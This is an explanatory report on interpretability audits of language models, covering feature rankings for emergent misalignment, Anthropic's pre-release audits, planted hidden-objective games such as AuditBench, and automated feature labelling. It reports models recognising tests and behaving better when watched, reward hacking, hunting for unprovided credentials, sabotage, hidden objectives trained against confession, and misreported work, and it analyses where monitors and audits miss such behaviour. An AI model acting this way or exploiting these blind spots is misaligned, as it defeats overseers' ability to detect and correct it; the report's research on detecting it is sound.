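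The protective features also had counterparts. When Vetter and colleagues added a Gemma 2 feature for polite expressions of uncertainty to the model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.5% to 1.25%. They also found that the features best at causing misalignment were not always good at removing it. The strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behaviour in every field.

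The activation ranking looked less useful here than in GPT-4o. Among the features the team steered with, higher-ranked ones did not tend to have stronger effects. All of these features came from a top-200 list, so the result is little evidence of whether features ranked much lower are less likely to matter. Still, a team with time for only 50 features would have had no good reason to choose the first 50 on the list.

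The rankings also varied by field. A Gemma 3 feature for justifications of lethal force ranked 200th in the legal comparison, the last place that qualified, but 4,063rd in the medical comparison. In the security comparison, its activation fell. Based on the ranks that Vetter and colleagues publish for the 25 successful features, the legal lists alone would have included 19, the security lists 18 and the medical lists 17. A team studying only one field would have missed between six and eight of these features, plus any that made none of the three fields' lists.

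As a control, the researchers steered with 50 random features per model from the same top-200 lists. Choosing features by reading their explanations worked much better. In Gemma 2, for example, the chosen features produced misaligned answers at an average rate of 4.63%, against 0.06% for the random ones. But the team warns that it could have overlooked features whose explanations didn't sound relevant. Some of the features that worked had bland explanations, such as one in Gemma 2 labelled "emphatic discourse framing", which made 15% of answers misaligned.

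The random features are the closest thing in these studies to a validation sample, although they were drawn only from features that had made a list. The averages for Gemma 2 and Llama are so low that none of the 50 random features in either model can have reached 4%. With zero in 50, up to 5.8% of the pool could still be relevant, at 95% confidence. If the three lists together held 400 different features, that would be 23 features, while the team found seven in Gemma 2 and four in Llama. The sample is therefore too small to show that the team found most of the relevant features.

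### Explaining one behaviour and auditing a model

Wang and colleagues could fairly defend their main claim without high recall, because they wanted to explain a single behaviour. A few features are enough for that if adding them produces the behaviour and subtracting them reduces it. The toxic persona feature passes both tests, and it would still be a cause if they found another hundred causal features.

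The defence is weaker if the explanation is supposed to be complete. The ten persona features left out the loss of the assistant persona, which OpenAI now considers part of the mechanism. The discovery of this loss also suggested another remedy, because developers can restore the assistant features as well as suppress the harmful ones.

The defence does not cover the longer-term use that Wang and colleagues hope for, which is early warning of misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated. They describe their own case as relatively straightforward. They knew what the behaviour was, a model could grade it, and a ready-made set of questions brought it out. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so its harmful effects were likely to be among the largest changes in the model.

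The task was much harder in another experiment in the same paper, where the behaviour was less obvious. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks. The model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but it more often removed safety checks and more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it did not have. The toxic persona feature had become somewhat more active, which might have served as a warning. Steering with that feature did not increase the deception about tools, but steering with a feature for one character lying to another did. This second feature was not among the original ten.

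Companies that audit a model before release have a harder task, because they must choose features without knowing which behaviour they are looking for. Even if their list turns up useful features, they can't infer that few remain outside it. Causal features are probably so rare that checking the rest at random would require a very large sample.

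## Anthropic's pre-release audits: choosing which features staff inspect

Anthropic releases each Claude model with a system card, a long report on the tests its staff ran. Since September 2025, several of these cards have included audits of the model's internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first such audit of a leading model.

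### Claude Sonnet 4.5: features that grew during training

The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through fine-tuning, and checked that the SAE also worked on other snapshots. They ran an early snapshot and the finished model on several sets of prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Four of the prompt sets tested for misbehaviour such as blackmail and sabotage.

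Anthropic lists the ten features that rose most on each of six sets. "Fake or suspicious content" made the list in all four tests of misbehaviour and came first in two. Together with features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety, it filled 10 of the 40 places in those tests. Features for formatting or fragments of words filled many of the others. The feature numbers run past one million, so the dictionary must hold at least that many features. Anthropic doesn't say how many people reviewed the features or how far below tenth place they read. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people wrote the labels for only five features on the published lists.

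The rankings suggested that the model had increasingly come to see the test scenarios as staged. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the team steered against 14 directions that seemed related to recognising tests. Without steering, the model remarked that it was being tested in more than 80% of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and it never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common, and steering against some of them raised misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%. Steering with ten random features affected the remarks less and caused no misbehaviour. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain only part of the model's good record, since the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering.

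The experiment also gives some evidence of what the rankings missed. Only four of the 14 directions were features from the rankings. Another six were features the team found in other ways, for instance by looking at what was active when the model mentioned a test. None of these six is on the published lists, although they may have ranked just below tenth place. If a feature counts as relevant when suppressing it reduces remarks about tests, a reviewer who read only those lists would have missed at least six of the ten relevant features the team knew of.

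Anthropic also reports finding no features for deception or secrecy in the comparison, but calls the experiments "far from airtight". A deception feature already active in the early snapshot would not have risen, and one that became active on only a few tokens would have changed the average very little.

### Starting from a list of concepts

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic staff first listed concepts that worried them, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated system then built pairs of contrasting prompts for each concept, and staff used these pairs to find the matching features. They monitored the features on a fraction of the transcripts from the later stages of training, and Claude filtered the flagged transcripts for notable cases. One class of test-awareness features activated for a genuine reason on about one transcript in 1,000. Staff traced these activations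 to several kinds of training task that made the model suspicious, such as one that required it to use a database nobody had set up.

Anthropic applied the method on a larger scale to Claude Mythos Preview and added a threshold. For each feature, the team recorded the highest activation in each sampled transcript and flagged the transcript if it reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading a story about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained. In one of these transcripts, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on.

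The threshold controls the workload but not recall. By definition, a feature reaches its 99th percentile on 1% of ordinary transcripts, even if the model has done nothing wrong. If 20 features activated independently, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would reach at least one threshold, so Claude would have to discard most of what it received. But if 3% of transcripts contained real manipulation, the 1% with the strongest activations could include at most a third of those. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many real problems fell below the threshold or how many Claude discarded.

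The Mythos Preview audit also weakens the case for ranking features by how much their activation changed during training, because the team found no clear correlation between that change and how much steering with a feature affected the model's behaviour. Steering can also mislead a reviewer who tries only one strength, by making a feature that can cause harm look protective. In one transcript, the model hunted for login credentials it had not been given. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code made the model stop and refuse, apparently because the feature also represents such code as wrong. In other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

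### From features to probes

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes wider monitoring. Staff trained probes for concerns they had listed in advance, including dishonesty, emotions and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked), instead of picking features from a dictionary. They ran the probes on every transcript during most of the later training, so they no longer depended on a sample. As before, Claude filtered the top-scoring transcripts, and people saw only the most worrying ones.

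A probe can miss cases it should detect even when it is run everywhere. A probe for boredom unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model had copied a reference solution and presented the result without disclosing the copying. Anthropic doesn't report whether the reward-hacking probe also flagged that transcript, so staff may have found the case by luck.

By September, Anthropic had changed the procedure again. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an investigation of transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. A Claude-based investigator looked for places where the model's internal activity differed from what it wrote, and people reviewed groups of its findings. In one case, an early snapshot claimed to have tested two strategies for a computer game when it had no way to run code, and its activations suggested that it represented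 the results as invented. But Anthropic originally looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 because behavioural tests might miss subtle problems. An investigator that receives only flagged transcripts can explain the suspicious behaviour in them, but it can't find problems that leave no visible sign.

### Too many activations

Feature activations are hard to read, which helps explain these changes. In its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic attributes the large number of activations to ordinary SAEs processing one token at a time. At 300 active features per token, a 1,000-token reply produces 300,000 activations, many of which concern only syntax or word choice.

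The update proposes turn-averaged SAEs, which are trained to reconstruct the average of a model's activations over all the tokens in one message. This gives one set of active features for the whole message. Researchers tried this on a small Qwen model. In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and answered 95. The most active features in an ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, while the most active one in the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

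Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two methods. It had to identify a message among ten using only that message's features, and succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often point to exact words. When asked which features described a message more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. Anthropic calls this second measure "coverage", but it is the rate at which a judge preferred those features, not the share of relevant features found. Averaging could also hide brief events. A direction active on only five tokens of a 1,000-token reply would contribute 0.5% of its usual strength to the average, so a single lie in a long reply might barely affect it.

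### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V turns the activations h for one token into a few short passages of text. The reconstructor R sees only that text and tries to recover the activations. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error:

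error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

We don't know what a model's activations encode, so we can't directly check whether a description of them is accurate. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the company instead judges a description by how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from it. The autoencoders in the study recovered 60% to 80% of the variance. The training does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, but the researchers first train the verbaliser, which writes them, on summaries by Claude to keep its output in ordinary language.

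An NLA describes activations without needing a question. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions, such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are wary of such answers because the oracle can use the question to guess the answer. Simple wording changes also raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

NLAs helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" first language. Staff then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In a separate test on a model with a planted objective, auditing agents with an NLA could find the root cause without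 seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help them do this. But the NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual bad habits that the agents found.

The researchers also used NLAs to look for signs of test awareness that didn't appear in the model's replies. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 NLA descriptions referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's replies never mentioned a test.

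The method's misses showed up in a blackmail evaluation, where the model often wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA measure was lower than the rate of these remarks, partly because they took up a small part of replies thousands of tokens long, so the random tokens often fell elsewhere. If signs of suspicion appeared on 1% of tokens, 50 random tokens would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Reading more tokens would not have solved the whole problem, because the descriptions failed to mention a test even for tokens right next to the remarks.

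NLA descriptions also contain made-up details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text, although their broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens. The choice of layer matters too, since descriptions from an NLA on a later layer of the model with the planted objective never mentioned the root cause. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

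### Asking questions or covering everything

Most of this work starts when someone notices an odd behaviour or names a worrying concept, then uses the tools to explain or find it. This makes sense when time is scarce and most features are irrelevant, and the case of the Russian replies shows that it can lead to a repair. Reading every feature in the dictionary would take far longer and would still miss anything the dictionary lacks.

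The weakness of question-driven audits is that someone has to think of the question. The comparison of snapshots in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit is a good argument for looking more broadly. Staff had already noticed the model remarking on tests more often, but they ranked the features without specifying a concept, and the result helped persuade them to make test recognition their main subject. Question-driven audits also give no basis for estimating what remains to be found. An NLA doesn't even have a fixed list of features over which to calculate recall. A team could still define recall as the share it found of all transcripts with a hidden problem, but it would need to check a random sample of the transcripts it had not flagged.

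Anthropic's accounts of these reviews include neither a stopping rule nor an estimate of recall. The closest thing to a stopping rule is a deadline, which doesn't depend on what the team has found. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, staff had 24 hours to run about a dozen quick assessments before colleagues could use the model as an agent inside the company.

Random samples would not be hard to add, because Anthropic already uses them elsewhere. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic drew 500 random transcripts from tests of chemical and biological capabilities and 300 from tests of hacking, and looked for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. A grading model scored every transcript 1 out of 10 or lower for this behaviour. If the grader was right every time, the true rate of deliberate underperformance was below about 0.6% in the chemical and biological tests and 1%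 in the hacking tests, both with 95% confidence. The check covered only what the model wrote. Randomly sampling transcripts that the probes did not flag would give a first estimate of what the probes miss.

### Who may check

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 itself, but outside evaluators also tested different versions of the model, and Anthropic considered their results in its risk assessments and its decision to release the model. One of them, METR, tested the model's ability to automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk was low. But Anthropic's account of the NLA investigation mentions no outside reviewers, so readers have to rely on the company's own description of what it checked.

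To estimate recall, an assessor would need to know what the company's staff had reviewed and be free to sample the rest. The main results would be the sample's size and the number of relevant items in it. The company would have little reason to keep those two numbers secret, because they would reveal little about how it builds its models.

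## Models with planted objectives: measuring whether a ranking finds the answer

Auditors of a real model have no list of its dangerous features, so they can't count the ones they missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a bad behaviour into a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. If the auditors miss it, the researchers will know and can often tell at which step it was missed.

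### The hidden-objective auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this kind of test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Reward models score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers used invented research documents to teach a model that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as for answers that recommend films or give numbers with needless decimal places. They then planted the objective by training the model to exploit these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

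*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that teams with interpretability tools did materially better than a team without access to the data. This comparison doesn't isolate what the feature search contributed, because access to the data differed as well. The search was also made easier because the SAE's training data included the invented documents, so the SAE was more likely to have a feature related to the objective.

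Human teams can't play again once they know the answer, and four teams are too few for reliable statistics. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play many times. With chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, the agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so pooling did no better than a few extra attempts could have. The interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

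A replication shows more clearly how the ranking performs. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and used a public SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They summed each feature's activation on the token that introduces the assistant's reply, across all the prompts in one of their training datasets, and read the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a preference, such as when it recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote.

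An auditor might still have passed over the feature. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry, so a label written for that model would not have looked suspicious. The ranking also used prompts from the data that planted the objective, which an outside auditor would not have. The team did not run an auditing game and doesn't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the answer.

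### AuditBench: 14 behaviours in 56 models

Testing a method on a single planted objective reveals little about how it would do on others. AuditBench has 14 objectives, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code only to satisfy the tests while presenting it as a complete solution. The researchers planted each objective in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. Two of the four copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from invented documents that describe it. Within each pair, the copies received different kinds of training against confessing.

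The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. All the sets included some form of chat with the model, and one added features from a public SAE, which reached the agent through several filters:

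1. The researchers ran the model on 50 fixed prompts and recorded its activations at one layer.
2. They kept the 50 most active features at each token position.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features that tracked syntax or other low-level patterns.
4. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored how well the features at each position fitted a common theme, and the researchers discarded every position that scored below 0.4.

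They chose 0.4 by trying 11 thresholds on 12 of the models, where they could check how much evidence of the planted behaviour survived. Few teams that filter features can test a cut-off this way. However, the last filter could discard an alarming feature that was active among several unrelated ones, because the position would get a low score. The 50 prompts were also generic, so a feature that becomes active only in special circumstances might never have reached the filters.

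With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The SAE features helped it little on any type of model. The three best tools, with success rates of 51.6% to 58.0%, didn't use the model's internals. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, for example with the opening words of the reply already filled in, and returned the results to the agent.

The features did help in one case. Some of the models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. With each of three other tools, it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs.

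A run can fail even when the ranking succeeds. On a model that wrote code only to satisfy the tests, the SAE tool returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were directly relevant to the behaviour. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore also used a classifier, which was given the answer, to judge whether each tool's outputs contained strong evidence. This test is more useful for measuring a ranking's recall, because it doesn't depend on how well the agent follows up.

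### Reference feature atlases

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) uses two dictionaries to separate what is new in an altered model from what many models share, which neither of the previous experiments tried to do.

The first dictionary, the atlas, covers a panel of four reference models. All four process the same text, and one encoder turns their activations h₁ to h₄ into a single list of feature activations z. Each model i has its own decoder Dᵢ, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared list:

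hᵢ ≈ Dᵢz

The atlas has 65,536 features, and researchers have to interpret them only once. To attach a new model, they run it and the panel on the same text, leave z as it is, and fit one new decoder D by linear regression. The part of the new model's activations h that this decoder can't rebuild is the residual:

r = h − Dz

The second dictionary is a small SAE trained on r. Dz should capture most of what the new model shares with the panel, so a planted objective should stand out in the residual.

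Wu and Che tested this on Mistral and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters each. For each model, they used an atlas built without it. They planted three objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's epicycles, and working the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. For each objective, they ranked the 4,096 features of the second dictionary by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the objective than on control transcripts. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs (three per model, each averaged over the three objectives). Subtracting the directions of the top six features while the model wrote its answers reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero.

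The baselines were an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, both trained only on the altered Mistral models. On average, the best feature for the objective ranked 12th with the SAE and 9th with the crosscoder. Even 12th out of about 4,000 is very high, though Wu and Che count these results as a failure. Someone who planned to read 50 features would probably have found the objective with any of the three methods.

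The atlas also had an advantage in its training data. In the dessert example, 59% of the tokens used to train the second dictionary came from transcripts made to bring out the objective, whereas each baseline trained on 400 million tokens. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing what the panel shares. More importantly for an audit, all three rankings used prompts written around the objective, so the comparison doesn't test whether the methods could find an unknown objective.

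The method misses any dangerous habit that all the reference models share, because the atlas counts it as normal and leaves it out of the residual. The residual also contains things that aren't new, since the atlas left between 31% and 53% of the variance unexplained even in the models it was trained on.

### Planted behaviours as known positives

With planted behaviours, a team can estimate recall without a large random sample, because it already knows what the relevant items are:

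estimated recall = planted items found ÷ planted items in total

Anthropic has come close to doing this with a different agent, which looks for worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with a model. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, an estimated recall of 70%. If the same search had also found 35 natural problems, the best guess would be that there were 50, 15 of them still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, from the share of marked animals that they catch again.

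Ten items give only a rough estimate of recall. If a method finds seven of ten, its true recall could be as low as 39%, at 95% confidence. A team that found all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours could claim a recall of at least 81%, but it would need to find 29 out of 29 to claim 90%. The behaviours must all be different, because planting one behaviour in four models, or repeating a run with a new random seed, shows how reliable a method is on that behaviour but gives little evidence about others. Wu and Che's method found all three of their objectives every time, but three objectives would only support a claim of at least 37%.

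The team also has to check that each planted item is there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. If an audit found six of those seven, its recall would be 86%, but a team that counted all 13 as positives would report 46%.

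A planted behaviour may have several features in the dictionary or none, so to test a ranking of features, the team would also have to look for features that change the behaviour when steered and count those as the known positives. A ranking that put one relevant feature first and nine others last would get a perfect score on Wu and Che's measure, which is the rank of the first relevant feature.

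Known positives can also show where an audit goes wrong. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. Working alone, the automated auditor caught only one saboteur. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts per model and almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and wrote an overall summary. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Ranking features by their average change in activation could hide evidence in the same way.

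### Are natural dangers as easy to find?

There is good reason to doubt the assumption, shared by all these estimates, that an audit is as likely to find a natural danger as a planted one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking. The team ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on unrelated web texts and compared the activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. The average difference revealed the subject of the training. When the team used this difference to steer a baking model, the model answered an unrelated request with text about cakes. An AI agent given this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

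The traces mostly disappeared when the team mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once, so a behaviour that emerges from it may leave no such trace. Ranking features by how much their activation changes would probably benefit most from the traces, so this method could look much better on planted behaviours than on natural ones.

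AuditBench shows that an agent's success rate depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though the two groups differed only in how they were trained to have the same 14 behaviours. The easiest group had learned from documents about the behaviour, while the hardest had learned from demonstrations mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations and had also had the stronger training against confessing. A team could therefore more than double its apparent recall by choosing a planting method that makes behaviours easier to find.

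Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They searched a model's ordinary replies for surprising behaviour and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30. An AI agent then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour, from the transcript alone or with help from an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here.

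This is a warning about relying on planted behaviours, but it doesn't measure how highly a ranking would place a natural danger. The agent had to predict causes rather than search for features, and it couldn't steer the model. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated ones may be represented more clearly inside the model.

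But methods tested on planted behaviours can also find natural ones. The agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also found real ones in Claude 4 models, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". Wu and Che applied their method to an unaltered Qwen model and found a group of features for law-and-order arguments about politics. Subtracting these features reduced the share of answers framed that way from 100% to 42%. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o existed before the fine-tuning that made the model act maliciously, so planted behaviour can also work through natural features. Nobody knows how many natural behaviours these methods missed.

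Planted behaviours could be harder to find than natural flaws in some respects, since AuditBench's models were trained not to confess and a natural flaw may not be concealed in this way. But narrow training also leaves traces, so on balance planted tests probably overstate recall. They are most useful for rejecting a ranking, because one that misses planted features is unlikely to do better on natural ones. A team that wants to quote a recall figure should plant behaviours in several ways, mix in unrelated training data and report the result for the hardest group, which in AuditBench would be 22% rather than 51%.

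## Automated labelling: language models as first reviewers of features

In AuditBench, a small Claude model discarded syntax features before the auditing agent saw the rest. Some step like this is hard to avoid, because a person spending one minute per feature would need about 16,700 hours to read a dictionary of a million features. A language model can label every feature, and people can then search or rank the labels. But they may never see a relevant feature if its label is misleading, so the labeller's errors limit the recall of the whole review.

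### Generating and scoring explanations

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published an open-source pipeline that made labelling on this scale affordable. The group estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which followed in October 2024, describes a three-step pipeline. It first runs the model on 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature activates. It then shows Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token excerpts for each feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asks for a short description of the pattern. For a feature active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the explanation described words for movement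 or change, often a return or reversal. Finally, a language model scores the explanation by using it to predict where the feature is active.

Some features drop out at the first step because they never activate on the sampled text, which leaves nothing to explain. This happened to an average of 15% of features in one set of Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,000 features each. Longer excerpts reduced the share to 5%, and text closer to the dictionaries' training data reduced it to 1%.

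EleutherAI's researchers score an explanation as a classifier, by its precision and recall. Recall here means the share of a feature's activating texts that the explanation covers, not the share of relevant features that a review finds. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" would cover every case, but also many texts on which the feature doesn't activate. "Stop after don't" would make no false predictions but would miss the cases with "won't".

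The table shows four scoring methods. The costs are for scoring 100,000 features, with Llama 70B as the scorer for the first three methods. To check the scores, people rated how well 81 explanations matched the texts that activated the features. The last column gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and these ratings.

| Method | What the scorer does | Cost | Correlation with people |
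|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks out the excerpts that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar each excerpt is to the explanation | $50 | 0.32 |

Scoring an explanation by detection or fuzzing costs 0.5 to 0.7 cents per feature, using 100 excerpts per method. Writing the explanation costs about 0.02 cents. At these 2024 prices, a team could explain a million features for about $200 but would pay about $12,600 to score them with both methods. Using both is worthwhile because they catch different mistakes. For example, an explanation that names the right word but ignores its context can score well on fuzzing but badly on detection.

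A feature with a low score can still be important. One Gemma 2 feature makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. The researchers therefore added intervention scoring, which steers the model with the feature and measures how much more plausible this makes the explanation to a scorer that reads the output. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A team that discarded every feature with a low fuzzing score would lose some whose effects are easy to describe, and a causal definition of relevance depends on those effects.

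*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them with new prompts. For Gemma 2 models, this improved on labels written in a single attempt. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaces free-text labels, which can be vague and inconsistent, with a structured language that is equally accurate and more consistent. Consistency makes labels easier to search, since a search for "deception" would not find a feature labelled "insincere statements".

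### Safe-SAIL: labelling features in four domains

EleutherAI's pipeline can label a whole dictionary. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead explains only the features that seemed related to four chosen domains (pornography, politics, violence and terror). The features come from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. The politics domain includes a category for cults, with a persecuted member of the Church of Almighty God as an example, so another company's safety team might well have counted different features as relevant.

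The researchers trained several dictionaries of 20,480 features on queries and replies about the four domains, and wanted to choose one without explaining the features in all of them. They took 10,000 queries and had a language model rewrite each to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. In one pair, police shoot a hostage-taker dead in the original and only injure him in the rewrite. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share of pairs in which it activated on the original but not on the rewrite. They counted the features for which this share exceeded 25%.

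To see whether this count predicted the number of useful features, they also explained the features in each dictionary. These are the results for five dictionaries trained on the same layer, which differ in how many features may be active at once:

| Active features | Reconstruction error | Features above 25% | Safety features after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
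| 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |

The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error contained no usable safety features, so choosing by that measure would have been a serious mistake. Choosing by the count led to the best dictionary, but the comparison was biased in the count's favour. The researchers chose the 25% threshold because it separated these dictionaries, and they used the same kind of query pairs to decide which features to explain.

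That decision depended on two thresholds. A feature passed if at least three quarters of the queries that activated it were originals and it activated on more than 20% of the originals in at least one of the more than 70 categories. With 100 pairs in a category, a feature active on 30 originals and 6 rewrites would pass, but one active on 10 originals and no rewrites would fail. Weng and colleagues kept the second threshold low because they expected most features to be narrower than a category, but it still excludes the narrowest ones. Because of feature splitting, it would probably exclude more features in a larger dictionary.

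DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, then explained the remaining features from texts at several levels of activation. Its explanations scored higher on average than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet or QwQ-32B. To reduce the amount of text the scoring model had to generate, the researchers divided each text into eight segments and asked the model whether each segment would activate the feature, rather than asking for a number at every token. This cut the model's output by about 55%, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with the token-by-token scores. The finished database covers five layers and holds 1,758 labelled features, 309 of them about pornography.

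Weng and colleagues checked the explanations in three ways. First, they scored each explanation by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The average score in the chosen dictionary was 0.29. They consider anything above 0.2 interpretable, but a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in a feature's activation. Second, they had people label activations token by token for 200 randomly chosen features and compared the resulting scores with the automatic ones. Third, they steered the model with a few features and saw effects that matched the explanations.

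All three checks used only features that had already passed the filter, so they give some evidence of the database's precision but none of its recall. Estimating recall would require a random sample of the features that failed.

### Explanations that fit only the strongest activations

The easiest way to explain a feature is to show the labeller the texts that activate it most. EleutherAI's researchers tested explanations of more than 500 features on excerpts from each tenth of the feature's activation range. Compared with explanations based on samples from the whole range, those based on the top examples were better at ruling out texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Some explanations based on the whole range were too broad to be useful.

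Narrow labels are a problem when a feature's dangerous activations are not its strongest. A feature might activate most on betrayals in novels and more weakly when the model hides something from a user. A labeller that saw only the top examples would describe it as a fiction feature, and a reviewer would probably skip it. The 32-token excerpts could cause similar mistakes, because a lie may be recognisable only by comparing a reply with something much earlier in the conversation. EleutherAI's researchers expected their pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer passages.

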